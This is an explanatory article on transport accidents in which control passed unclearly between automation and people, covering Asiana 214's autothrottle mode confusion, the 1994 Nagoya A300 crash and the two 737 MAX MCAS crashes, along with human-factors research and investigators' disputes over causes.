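# Accident investigations in which it was unclear whether the software or the human had control

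## How control passes between people and software, and how investigators reconstruct it

Many airliners, trains and cars have software that can steer, brake, hold a speed or set engine power, and a person at the controls who can do the same. In some accidents, a pilot or driver believed the software was still doing something it had stopped doing, or the software kept counteracting a person's attempts to take over. Investigators have documented such accidents in the air, on railways and on roads, from the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, Japan, to car crashes in 2025 and 2026.

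Control authority is the power to determine what the vehicle does at a given moment. The human or the software can hold it alone, or they can divide it by function, so that one steers while the other sets the speed. A transfer of control occurs when that authority passes from software to human, from human to software, or from one human to another.

### Trading and sharing

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) distinguishes between trading control and sharing it, a distinction engineers still use. A human and a computer trade control when they work on the same task at different times, and share it when they work on the task simultaneously. A driver using cruise control trades control of the car's speed, handing it to the system and taking it back by braking. A lane-keeping system that applies force to the steering wheel while the driver is holding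 it shares control of the steering, because the wheel's angle depends on both of them.

Trading control and sharing it tend to go wrong in different ways. With trading, a task can go unattended because the human thinks the software is handling it. With sharing, the human and the software can push against each other on the same control, and the human feels resistance without knowing where it comes from.

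Dividing control by function creates a risk because the functions interact. The French air accident bureau, the BEA (2014), described an airliner flying with its autopilot on and its automatic thrust off. The autopilot correctly levelled off at 4,000 feet, but the pilots controlled the thrust, which was at idle and too low to maintain speed in level flight.

Accident reports describe control passing between people and software in four main ways. The software may issue a takeover request, such as a chime, a flashing message or a vibrating seat, to alert the human to resume control. The human may take control by pressing a disconnect button or by an override, which is an input, such as a turn of the wheel, that displaces the software's command. A transfer can also be silent, with no alert or only a small change on a display. Finally, it can be partial, when some functions pass and others stay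 where they were. These categories overlap. For example, a driver who cancels automatic speed control with the brake pedal while automatic steering stays on has taken control, but only partially. A transfer that is both silent and partial is especially hard to notice, because the functions still running make it look as if nothing has changed.

How much the human must notice unaided depends on the kind of system. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, partial automation, the software steers and controls speed, but the driver remains responsible for driving and must supervise constantly to spot situations the software cannot handle. At Level 3, conditional automation, the software drives unsupervised within set conditions, and the driver must respond to a takeover request. According to *Transport safety and human factors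 in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), the driver need not stay ready to take control from Level 4 upwards.

Railways have a separate scale, the grades of automation. In grade 1 a driver drives the train, and automatic train protection brakes it if it exceeds a speed limit. In grade 2 automatic train operation accelerates and brakes the train between stations, while a driver in the cab watches the line and deals with disruptions. Grades 3 and 4 have no driver in the cab.

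### Mode confusion: Asiana 214

A mode is a state of the automation that determines which functions it performs and how it responds to human inputs. Mode confusion occurs when the human believes the automation is in a different mode from the one it is in, which can happen even when nothing is broken.

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the sequence in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The captain flying was still in training on the 777, with an instructor beside him and a third pilot observing. The aircraft was too high, so he selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. That mode flies the aircraft to a preset altitude,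 which was above the aircraft at the time, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

That movement of the levers put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD. The autothrottle is software that adjusts engine power to maintain a chosen speed, but in HOLD it does not control airspeed, and the thrust stays where the pilot sets it with the levers. None of the three pilots noticed the change.

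*Automation exceptions and flight path management* (Cox, 2014) gives the view of the NTSB investigator who handled the operational side of the case. The only notice of the transfer was the word HOLD, shown in green on a display in front of each pilot. For 70 seconds the engines stayed at idle while the aircraft sank from 1,500 feet to 86 feet and slowed from 169 knots to 109. A pilot pushed the levers forward 28 seconds after the speed fell below the selected approach speed of 137 knots.

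The captain told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working" (Jacobsen, 2013, *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*). He had some reason to think so. The 777's autothrottle normally engages by itself if the speed stays below a minimum for one second, but not when it is in HOLD mode. According to Cox, Boeing's manual was unclear about this exception, the training slides left it out, and the simulator exercise on the feature did not show it. Many other 777 pilots investigators interviewed did not know of it either.

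Other details made the division of control even harder to follow. The flight directors, which display steering guidance to the pilots, have two switches, and the crew never had both off at the same time. The NTSB found that if they had, the autothrottle would have changed to a mode that held 137 knots. The aircraft had a low-speed alert, but its designers meant it for cruising flight, when pilots have altitude to spare, not for the last seconds of an approach.

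The Board's probable cause, its formal statement of why an accident happened, was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, monitored the airspeed poorly, and went around too late. It listed the complexity of the automation, and the inadequate description of it by Boeing and in Asiana's training, among the contributing factors. Cox is firm that the automation worked exactly as designed. He finds the misunderstanding easy enough to explain, but finds it hard to understand why three pilots did not act on a plainly falling airspeed on a clear day with the runway in full view.

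### Why people monitor automation poorly

In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial process plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's remaining tasks are usually to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and she argued that automation makes people worse at both.

Lisanne Bainbridge's paper "Ironies of Automation" cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. There is also a problem of principle. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster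 and better than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

Taking over is no easier, because manual skill fades without practice and a takeover tends to come when something has already gone wrong and calls for more skill than usual. It also takes time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their turn at the controls to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once has very little information. Automation can make this worse by correcting for a developing fault, which hides the fault until the automation can no longer correct for it. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

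Her half-hour limit does not explain Asiana 214, where the critical period lasted about a minute and the crew were busy. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Expectancy seems the most important, since a pilot who believes the software is holding the speed has little reason to check the speed.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested the effect of handing decisions to a machine. Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using stored rules, and compared different levels of human control over it. The expert system then failed, and people had to decide for themselves. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on and what would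 happen next. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively following a solution they were given. The experiment measured delay in a laboratory task, so it supports this mechanism but doesn't establish how many seconds a pilot or driver would lose.

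Working with some help from a computer can work better than doing everything by hand. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) reports an experiment in which thirty students eliminated coloured boxes moving across a screen, with the work divided between student and computer in ten different ways. In some runs, the experimenters returned full manual control to the students three times without warning, for a minute each time. The students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out, and missed the most when they worked entirely by hand.

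A review of four transport sectors by Papadimitriou and colleagues included 41 studies of roads and 21 of aviation, but only three of rail. In one of the road studies, a 2018 experiment by Victor and colleagues, drivers supervised highly but not perfectly reliable automation in a test vehicle until the experimenters staged a potential collision, and 28% of them crashed. Other driving studies have found that people with a reason to stay attentive notice more with automation on than off, because it frees them to look around.

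Strauch (2017), a retired NTSB investigator, concluded that the problems Bainbridge raised remained unresolved despite decades of research and accident inquiries. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her idea to the human factors profession, which had adopted it. They ask whether the profession's usual remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation can also enlarge the problem they are meant to reduce. The NTSB's proposals after Asiana 214 were largely of this kind: better training, a simpler autoflight system and a new low-energy alert.

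### What investigators work from

To reconstruct a transfer of control, investigators need to know what the machine was doing and what the person believed. In an aircraft, the flight data recorder stores lever positions, speeds and automation modes throughout the flight, and the cockpit voice recorder preserves what the crew said. Cars record less: the event data recorder in a typical car keeps about five seconds of speed and pedal data from before a crash, and often nothing on whether driver-assistance software was engaged. Newer rules on recording transfers address this gap. A manufacturer's own logs can also fill it, but the manufacturer holds them, knows how to decode them, and may be defending a lawsuit over the same crash.

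Interviews are the most direct evidence of what people believed, but they have limits. The Asiana pilots could explain what they had expected the autothrottle to do, but Cox reports that none of them could remember where the thrust levers had been or how much power the engines were producing in the last minutes. When the person at the controls has died, investigators have to infer what that person believed from recorded words and actions, and the same action often fits more than one belief.

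The BEA states that its investigations aim only to improve safety and do not apportion blame or liability. The NTSB takes a similar approach. *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash* (Kim, Melendez and colleagues, 2014) reports that the board's members avoid the term "pilot error", though they did speak of "mismanagement". A court decides whether a particular person or company broke a legal duty, using the evidence the parties bring and a set standard of proof. A safety board can name a confusing display as a contributing factor without deciding whether anyone was negligent in designing it. US law bars the use of the NTSB's probable cause finding in civil suits for damages. A court and a safety board can therefore reach different conclusions about the same crash without either being wrong.

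### What accidents cannot show

Accident files record transfers of control that failed, but nobody has a count of all transfers, so the failure rate can't be calculated. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, make the general point that an industry that collects data on errors but none on routine successes bases its decisions on a small and unrepresentative sample.

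In a thought experiment presented in slides, the NASA researcher Holbrook compared how often pilots manage malfunctions with how often human error plays a part in accidents. From 2007 to 2016, the world's jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, that is about 310 of them. If pilots manage a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, as observers riding in cockpits found, that is nearly 49 million flights. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published by the American pilots' union ALPA, divides the second figure by the first and gets more than 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error. The ratio shows how misleading the 80% is by itself, but it is not a success rate for transfers of control. Many of the malfunctions would have harmed nobody if the pilots had left them alone, and managing a malfunction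 need not involve taking over from software.

There is also no count of how often pilots encountered the problem involved in Asiana 214 without crashing. One of the airline's instructors had met the HOLD exception several times on approach without an accident, and he taught his students about it, including the captain who later crashed. Cox found that his warning never reached the company's manuals or Boeing. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from crews, has published other cases in which an autothrottle did not respond as the pilots expected and they were slow to notice the effect on the aircraft. These reports show that the confusion occurs without a crash, but because crews choose whether to file them, they cannot be used to measure how often. Valerie Gawron, an expert at MITRE, which runs the US aviation regulator's research centre, says that the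 industry has never had broad measures of what happens when safety issues arise on commercial flights. Accidents can therefore show how a transfer of control can fail, and in what circumstances, but not how likely it is to fail.

### Four questions for each case

The accidents differ in vehicle, decade and country, but the same four questions apply to all of them:

1. Who had control according to the software?
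2. Who had control according to the human?
3. What signal told the human who had it?
4. How much time remained?

The fourth needs the most care, because the answer depends on when you start counting. At San Francisco the engines had been at idle for 70 seconds when a pilot advanced the levers, and the speed had been too low for 28 seconds. But the crew became aware of the danger only at about 200 feet, and below 100 feet the aircraft could no longer climb away.

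## Nagoya 1994 and the Boeing 737 MAX: automatic trim working against the pilots

At San Francisco, nobody noticed that the software had stopped controlling the speed. In the next three accidents, software moved part of the aircraft's tail to pitch the nose one way while the pilots pushed or pulled on the controls to pitch it the other way. An Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994, and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The three crashes killed 610 people.

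### How trim can defeat the control column

Two surfaces at the tail of an airliner raise and lower its nose. The horizontal stabilizer is a small wing that can tilt as a whole by several degrees. The elevator is a hinged flap along the stabilizer's rear edge. When a pilot pushes or pulls the control column, only the elevator moves.

Pilots use the elevator for quick changes and the stabilizer for lasting ones. A change of speed, power or flap setting alters the aircraft's balance, so the pilot has to hold the column against a steady force. To avoid doing this for minutes at a time, the pilot tilts the stabilizer until the force disappears, which is called trimming. The pilot can trim with a thumb switch on the column or a large wheel on the centre pedestal, and an autopilot trims automatically.

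The pilot can use the elevator to oppose a wrongly positioned stabilizer, but only up to a point. On the A300, the stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, according to Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), so a degree of stabilizer has considerably more effect than a degree of elevator. Countering a badly mistrimmed stabilizer can take all the elevator's travel. Even before the elevator reaches its limit, the pilot has to hold a heavy force on the controls, and the nose swings as soon as the pilot relaxes.

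### China Airlines 140

China Airlines Flight 140, an A300-600R from Taipei with 271 people on board, was approaching Nagoya on the evening of 26 April 1994. The first officer was flying by hand with the autopilots off. At 20:14:05 local time, at about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go lever, which sets the automation to abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around). The lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction as fingers closing around the knob. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought he might have mistaken it for the button that disconnects the autothrottle, or caught it while adjusting the thrust.

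Engine power rose, and the pilots' display changed to show go-around mode. The captain noticed within about five seconds and told the first officer to "disengage it". The first officer pushed the column forward and reduced thrust, but not enough, and the aircraft flew level at about 1,040 feet, above its proper descent path.

At 20:14:18 one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The Commission could not establish which pilot did it, because neither mentioned it on the voice recording. The pilots may have wanted the autopilots to bring the aircraft back to the descent path in landing mode. But go-around mode was still selected, so the autopilots engaged in that mode and began trimming the nose up while the first officer was still pushing it down.

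The flight data recorder shows what followed.

| Local time | Event | Stabilizer, nose-up | Elevator, nose-down | Speed | Nose above horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | First officer triggers go lever | 5.3° | 0.3° | 141 knots | 4.0° |
| 20:14:18 | Both autopilots engage | 5.3° | 3.5° | 145 knots | 5.3° |
| 20:14:37 | Stabilizer reaches its nose-up limit | 12.3° | 8.5° | 138 knots | 3.5° |
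| 20:14:49 | First officer disconnects autopilots | 12.3° | 9.9° | 129 knots | 5.5° |
| 20:14:57 | Stall protection adds thrust | 12.3° | 9.9° | 127 knots | 8.6° |
| 20:15:03 | Captain takes the controls | 12.3° | 14.1° | 128 knots | 10.6° |
| 20:15:11 | Captain decides to go around | 12.3° | 14.1° | 135 knots | 21.5° |
| 20:15:25 | Stall warning sounds | 8.1° | 11.7° | 87 knots | 52.2° |

For the first half-minute the approach seemed to be recovering. The elevator cancelled the effect of the stabilizer, the first officer reduced thrust, and the aircraft started down again towards its normal path at about 1,000 feet a minute. The captain could see the runway and was probably judging the descent by eye. He could not feel the force on the column, and the first officer did not mention it.

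The first officer pressed the thumb trim switch three times, probably to relieve that force, but the switch does nothing while an autopilot is engaged. The captain told him twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. To leave that mode, the crew had to select a new mode for the vertical path and another for the heading. The Commission thought they probably only pressed the landing-mode button, which had no effect.

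When the first officer disconnected the autopilots at 20:14:49, the trimming stopped but the stabilizer stayed at its limit. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. The thumb switch would now have worked. Eight seconds later, alpha floor came on, a protection that applies maximum thrust when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, gets too close to a stall. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up, as the stabilizer was already doing.

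The captain took over, pushed the column fully forward and reduced thrust, but the nose kept rising. He asked, "What's the matter with this?" He then gave up on landing and applied full power, which made the climb steeper. He used the trim switch only in short bursts, so the Commission inferred that he never realised how far the stabilizer had moved. The aircraft stalled, reached about 1,730 feet and crashed beside the runway 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever; seven passengers survived.

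### Why pushing did not disconnect the autopilot

On this aircraft, a force of 15 kilograms on the column disconnected the autopilot in most modes. But in go-around mode and the last stage of an automatic landing, a firm enough push only detached the autopilot from the elevator. The autopilot stayed engaged and kept commanding the stabilizer. The pilot therefore controlled the elevator while the autopilot controlled the stabilizer, although both surfaces raise and lower the nose.

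This made pushing counterproductive. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes the autopilot as treating the pilot's push as a disturbance and applying more stabilizer to correct for it. The aircraft then responded less than the pilot wanted, so he pushed harder.

Airbus provided the override so that a pilot could overpower a malfunctioning autopilot, but its manual warned that counteracting the autopilot in these two modes could leave the aircraft dangerously out of trim. The Commission found the two passages hard to reconcile because the manual did not say when a pilot should override the autopilot and when not. A pilot who suspected a fault could easily read the manual as allowing him or her to push against the autopilot.

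The captain's beliefs are less certain. The Commission gave three possible reasons why he kept telling the first officer to push. He may not have known that the autopilots were engaged, or he may have thought that the first officer had already cancelled go-around mode. He may also have known that the autopilots were engaged and still in go-around mode, but believed that a pilot could safely override them, as his experience on the Boeing 747 could have suggested. The A300 encouraged the same belief by letting a pilot help the autopilot capture the landing beam with pressure on the column.

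The display showed go-around mode throughout, and the captain read it out, but neither pilot seems to have connected the mode with the stabilizer. The trim wheels turned as the stabilizer moved, and two indicators showed its position, but these were down on the centre pedestal in a dark cockpit.

A sound might have worked better, and the Commission thought a continuous one would have led the crew to suspect something and check. Airbus had originally designed the A300-600 to make a distinctive noise, the "whooler", whenever the stabilizer kept moving, including under autopilot. The British regulator complained that it sounded too much during automatic landings. Airbus then disabled it completely while an autopilot was in command, although the regulator had only asked for it to sound less.

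### Three earlier incidents, and a modification left for later

Airbus had already seen crews fight the autopilot in this way. In March 1985 an A300-600 went badly out of trim after its autopilot changed to altitude-hold mode. Airbus responded by developing the 15-kilogram disconnect, which the French authority approved three years later with the exceptions for landing and go-around. The next two incidents, at Helsinki in January 1989 and Moscow in February 1991, involved go-around mode. According to the Commission, the aircraft's attitude changed quickly in all three incidents, before the crew had time to understand the situation.

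In June 1993 Airbus issued service bulletin A300-22-6021, which extended the disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the modification as "Recommended", one step below "Mandatory". China Airlines decided to modify each flight control computer the next time it needed repair. This could have happened quickly, since the airline had sent eight of these computers for repair in 1992. But none failed in the ten months between the bulletin and the accident, so the aircraft that crashed still had the old software.

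The Commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots at Nagoya and prevented the mistrim. It criticised Airbus for taking years over the change and for not explaining the three incidents properly to airlines. It also criticised the French authority for not ordering the modification. The causes it listed also included the crew's accidental selection of go-around, their poor understanding of the automation, their poor coordination and the captain's late takeover.

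The pilots' training came close to covering the problem. When the first officer trained on a simulator in France in 1992, the instructor's checklist included a demonstration of autopilot misuse during a go-around, added after the Moscow incident. Somebody marked it as done, but the Commission could not find out what the first officer had been shown. The captain trained that year on a simulator in Thailand, using an older checklist without that item. French and Taiwanese officials told the Commission that the Thai simulator did not reproduce the override in go-around mode.

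France made the modification compulsory in August 1994, and China Airlines finished installing it in early September. The NTSB (1994) went further and recommended that the autopilot disconnect under a specified pilot force at any altitude and in any mode, and that crews get a clear alert whenever the stabilizer moved, whatever was moving it. The Commission noted that even in the modified A300, a pilot below 400 feet who held the column forward to stop the nose rising too far during a go-around could mistrim the aircraft in the same way.

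The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a team with NASA and European authorities to study how crews work with automated flight decks. The team's 1996 report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, began with Nagoya but found similar problems across manufacturers, aircraft types and airlines. The main problems were in how pilots managed automation and kept track of the aircraft's situation. Pilots did not always understand what the automation would do, and they differed over whether to turn it off when something abnormal happened.

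### MCAS and its single sensor

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engines generate extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which makes the control column easier to pull back when it should be getting harder. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the stabilizer to push the nose down in that situation. Creedy (2019) writes in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, so it could act only when the pilots had reason to think they were flying by hand.

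A small vane on each side of the MAX's nose measures the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. If that vane read too high, MCAS would push the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. A message that the two vanes disagreed could have helped the Lion Air crew, but it did not work on their aircraft because Boeing's software had mistakenly tied it to an optional display the airline had not bought.

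A single MCAS activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. Boeing had originally set the limit at 0.6 degrees, then raised it during development when it extended MCAS to lower speeds. A pilot could use the thumb switch to stop the movement and move the stabilizer back. But if the vane still read high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch, and could repeat this any number of times.

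On earlier 737s, moving the column against the direction of electric trim cut the trim off. Boeing bypassed this cutoff for MCAS because MCAS had to trim nose-down while a pilot was pulling the nose up, and the cutoff would have disabled it in the manoeuvre it was meant for. As a result, pulling back on the column, a pilot's natural reaction to the nose dropping, no longer stopped the trim when MCAS was commanding it.

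The pilots could still turn MCAS off with two cutout switches on the centre pedestal. These disconnected the electric trim, so the pilots then had to turn the trim wheel by hand. On the previous generation of 737, one switch cut off the automatic trim and the other cut off the thumb switches. A crew could therefore turn off the automatic trim and keep using the thumb switches, but on the MAX either switch cut off both.

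### What pilots knew, and how fast Boeing expected them to react

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training. It reasoned that a malfunction would look like a runaway stabilizer, for which pilots already memorize a procedure that ends with using the cutout switches. But the procedure described a runaway stabilizer as moving continuously, while MCAS stopped moving the stabilizer after some seconds, or when the pilot trimmed, and then started again.

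In a January 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had given misleading information about when MCAS could operate to the FAA group that set training requirements. In 2022, a Texas jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud. The admission and the acquittal concern different defendants, and neither established what caused the crashes.

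For its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and start responding within about three seconds. It expected the pilots to pull the column, trim the force away with the thumb switch, and use the cutout switches if the problem continued. Boeing's test pilots simulated unwanted stabilizer movement, but not the other effects of a failed vane. In September 2019 the NTSB pointed out that a failed vane had also set off a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings, and that the accident crews had not reacted as Boeing assumed. A US House committee later reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

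### Lion Air 610 and the flight before it

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on the morning of 29 October 2018. According to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, the aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board.

The left vane, a replacement fitted the day before, read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. From liftoff, the captain's column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began trimming nose-down. The captain trimmed back up, and this cycle repeated more than 20 times. He kept the aircraft roughly level, but he never used the cutout switches, and there is no sign that he worked out why the nose-down trim kept returning.

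Meanwhile, the first officer was looking through the handbook for the right checklist. The captain then handed him the controls without explaining that the aircraft needed repeated nose-up trim. The first officer pressed the trim switch more briefly than the captain had, so each MCAS activation removed more nose-up trim than he restored. Within about a minute, the aircraft was diving.

The same aircraft had the same problem the evening before, on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta that landed safely. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018), the preliminary report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, says that crew also had the shaking column and the conflicting instruments. After the nose had dropped three times, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he cut it off again and the crew trimmed by hand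 for the rest of the flight.

A third pilot, who was qualified on the type and travelling in the cockpit, was also there to help. He had time to watch because the other two were handling the aircraft and its checklists. One success with an extra pilot is weak evidence that the cutout switches were the obvious answer and the second crew missed it. The first crew had not diagnosed the fault either. They did not know that MCAS existed, and they stopped it by treating the movement as an ordinary trim failure.

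In the maintenance log, the captain reported the conflicting speed and altitude indications and a warning light, but not the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) connects this incomplete entry with the failure to fix the aircraft. The engineers worked on the symptoms he had reported, and the next crew took off with the same vane.

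### Ethiopian 302

In a November 2018 bulletin, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines that a faulty angle-of-attack reading could trim the nose down repeatedly. Boeing told pilots to use the runaway-stabilizer procedure and said they could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before moving the cutout switches. The bulletin did not name MCAS, though a message to airlines a few days later did.

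On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019), the left vane's reading jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, and the captain's column began to shake. At 08:40:00 local time, after the crew had retracted the flaps and the autopilot had disengaged, MCAS moved the stabilizer from 4.6 trim units to 2.1 in nine seconds. Each unit is one degree of stabilizer, and lower numbers mean more nose-down. The captain briefly trimmed back to 2.4. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS moved the stabilizer to 0.4.

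He trimmed again, for longer, and got back to 2.3. The first officer then suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. At 08:40:41 MCAS commanded more nose-down trim, but the stabilizer did not move. The crew, who knew less about the system than its designers did, had disabled MCAS about 40 seconds after it first activated.

But the stabilizer was still about two degrees further nose-down than when MCAS first came on, and the thumb switches no longer worked. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The faster it flew, the harder the pilots had to pull on the column and the harder it was to turn the trim wheel by hand. The first officer tried the wheel and said it was not working.

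At 08:43:11, after both pilots had been pulling for more than two minutes, the recorder registered two short nose-up inputs from a thumb switch, and the stabilizer moved slightly. Somebody must have turned the electric trim back on, presumably because the manual trim wheel had not worked. That also turned MCAS back on. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1.0, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

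### The disputes over maintenance and crew performance

The dispute over Lion Air is largely about maintenance. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* says that investigators thought the airline should have grounded the jet after its earlier faults, and that 31 pages were missing from its October maintenance logs. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement vane, and Indonesian investigators could not confirm that Lion Air's engineers had tested it properly after installing it.

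These failings explain why the vane was wrong, but not why one wrong vane could bring down an airliner. Vanes stick out into the airflow, where birds and ground equipment can hit them, and a safe design has to allow for that. The Ethiopian aircraft is good evidence for this point. Ethiopia's transport minister said that nothing was wrong before take-off and that the vane failed immediately afterwards, according to the state news agency (ENA, 2022).

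Indonesia's final report found contributing factors in both the software and the crew's actions. The nine factors, which World of Aviation (2019) reprinted, include Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, the lack of guidance on MCAS, the miscalibrated vane, the poor logbook entry and the way the crew handled the many alerts. Euronews (2019) summarized the part about pilots as saying that nobody had told them how to respond quickly if the system malfunctioned.

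The argument over Ethiopian 302 was sharper because investigators from three countries disagreed publicly. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) named only MCAS in its probable cause. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the finding, which attributes the crash to "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs caused by erroneous angle-of-attack data.

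The NTSB (2022) published its comments itself because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of its report. It agreed that MCAS had played a part, but thought the probable cause should also include the crew's handling of thrust and insufficient use of the electric trim. It thought a crew following the procedures of the time could have recovered. The NTSB (2023) then disputed the Ethiopian finding that the vane failed because of electrical faults dating from production, saying the evidence pointed to an impact, most likely with a bird. It also rejected a finding that crews had no documentation on MCAS, because Boeing had sent out information four months before the crash.

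France's BEA took a similar position in its *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023). It thought the crew's actions and poor coordination had contributed, especially before MCAS first activated, when the stall warning and conflicting speed readings already required a response. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepts that design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the disaster, but reports that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance played an even larger role.

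Ethiopian officials had said since April 2019 that the crew followed the manufacturer's procedures and still could not control the aircraft. The recorded data supports part of this account and part of the American criticism. The crew used the cutout switches, the central instruction in Boeing's bulletin, but they did so before trimming the aircraft back to neutral, and they never reduced the thrust. The thumb switch worked until they moved the cutout switches, so holding it for several more seconds would probably have left them with a flyable aircraft.

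Still, recovery depended on the pilots acting in a particular order, during a false stall warning, with the nose dropping and the ground close. The bulletin said only that pilots could trim before using the cutout switches, not that they must. A report that omits the crew's actions loses useful lessons about training and checklists. In 2019, however, the NTSB had itself criticised what Boeing expected of pilots, and it is hard to separate the crew's mistakes that year from a design that relied on crews not making them.

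### The redesign

The MAX returned to service in the United States after the FAA lifted its order in November 2020, ending what Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* counts as a 20-month grounding. Boeing had described the main changes to MCAS in 2019, in its response to the Lion Air report, and the approved version kept them:

- MCAS compares both vanes and does not activate if they disagree. The approved limit was a difference of 5.5 degrees.
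- It activates once for each high angle-of-attack event, so it cannot keep adding nose-down trim while one bad reading persists.
- It can never move the stabilizer so far that the pilots cannot control the nose with the column alone.

The FAA also required simulator training, a working message that alerts pilots when the vanes disagree, and revised checklists, including one for a runaway stabilizer. The flight control computers now check each other for faulty trim commands.

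Comparing the vanes would have kept MCAS from activating in either crash. The other two limits matter if the comparison fails, for example because both vanes give the same wrong reading. With those limits, the crew's survival no longer depends on finding the cause within seconds.

### What happened when the pilot opposed the software

| Pilot's action | A300-600R, autopilot in go-around mode, 1994 | 737 MAX with original MCAS |
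|---|---|---|
| Pushes or pulls the column | Elevator moves; autopilot trims further the other way | Elevator moves; MCAS carries on |
| Uses the thumb trim switch | No effect while the autopilot is engaged | Stops MCAS and moves the stabilizer back; MCAS can restart after five seconds |
| Turns the automation off | Trimming stops; stabilizer stays put; thumb switch works again | Trimming stops; stabilizer stays put; thumb switch stops working |

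At Nagoya the pilot's push on the column helped cause the mistrim. If he had let go in the first seconds after the autopilots engaged, they would have flown an ordinary go-around and the A300 would have been saved. On the MAX the pilots' pull didn't contribute to the mistrim, because a false reading was driving the stabilizer whatever they did with the column, and letting go would have made things worse. A general rule such as "don't fight the automation" would therefore have helped the Nagoya crew but been fatal advice for the two MAX crews.

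The manufacturers also fixed the problem in different ways. On the modified A300, pushing the column hard enough above 400 feet turns the autopilot off, so the pilot controls both surfaces again. On the MAX, the column still does not switch MCAS off, because MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling. Boeing limited what the software could do, so that the elevator could always overcome it. The Airbus solution gives the pilot full control, but the pilot has to notice the disconnection and check the trim. Boeing's works even if the pilot notices nothing, as long as its engineers have calculated the limit correctly for every speed and loading at which the aircraft flies.

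## Nogales 2006: an uncrewed aircraft passed from one console to another

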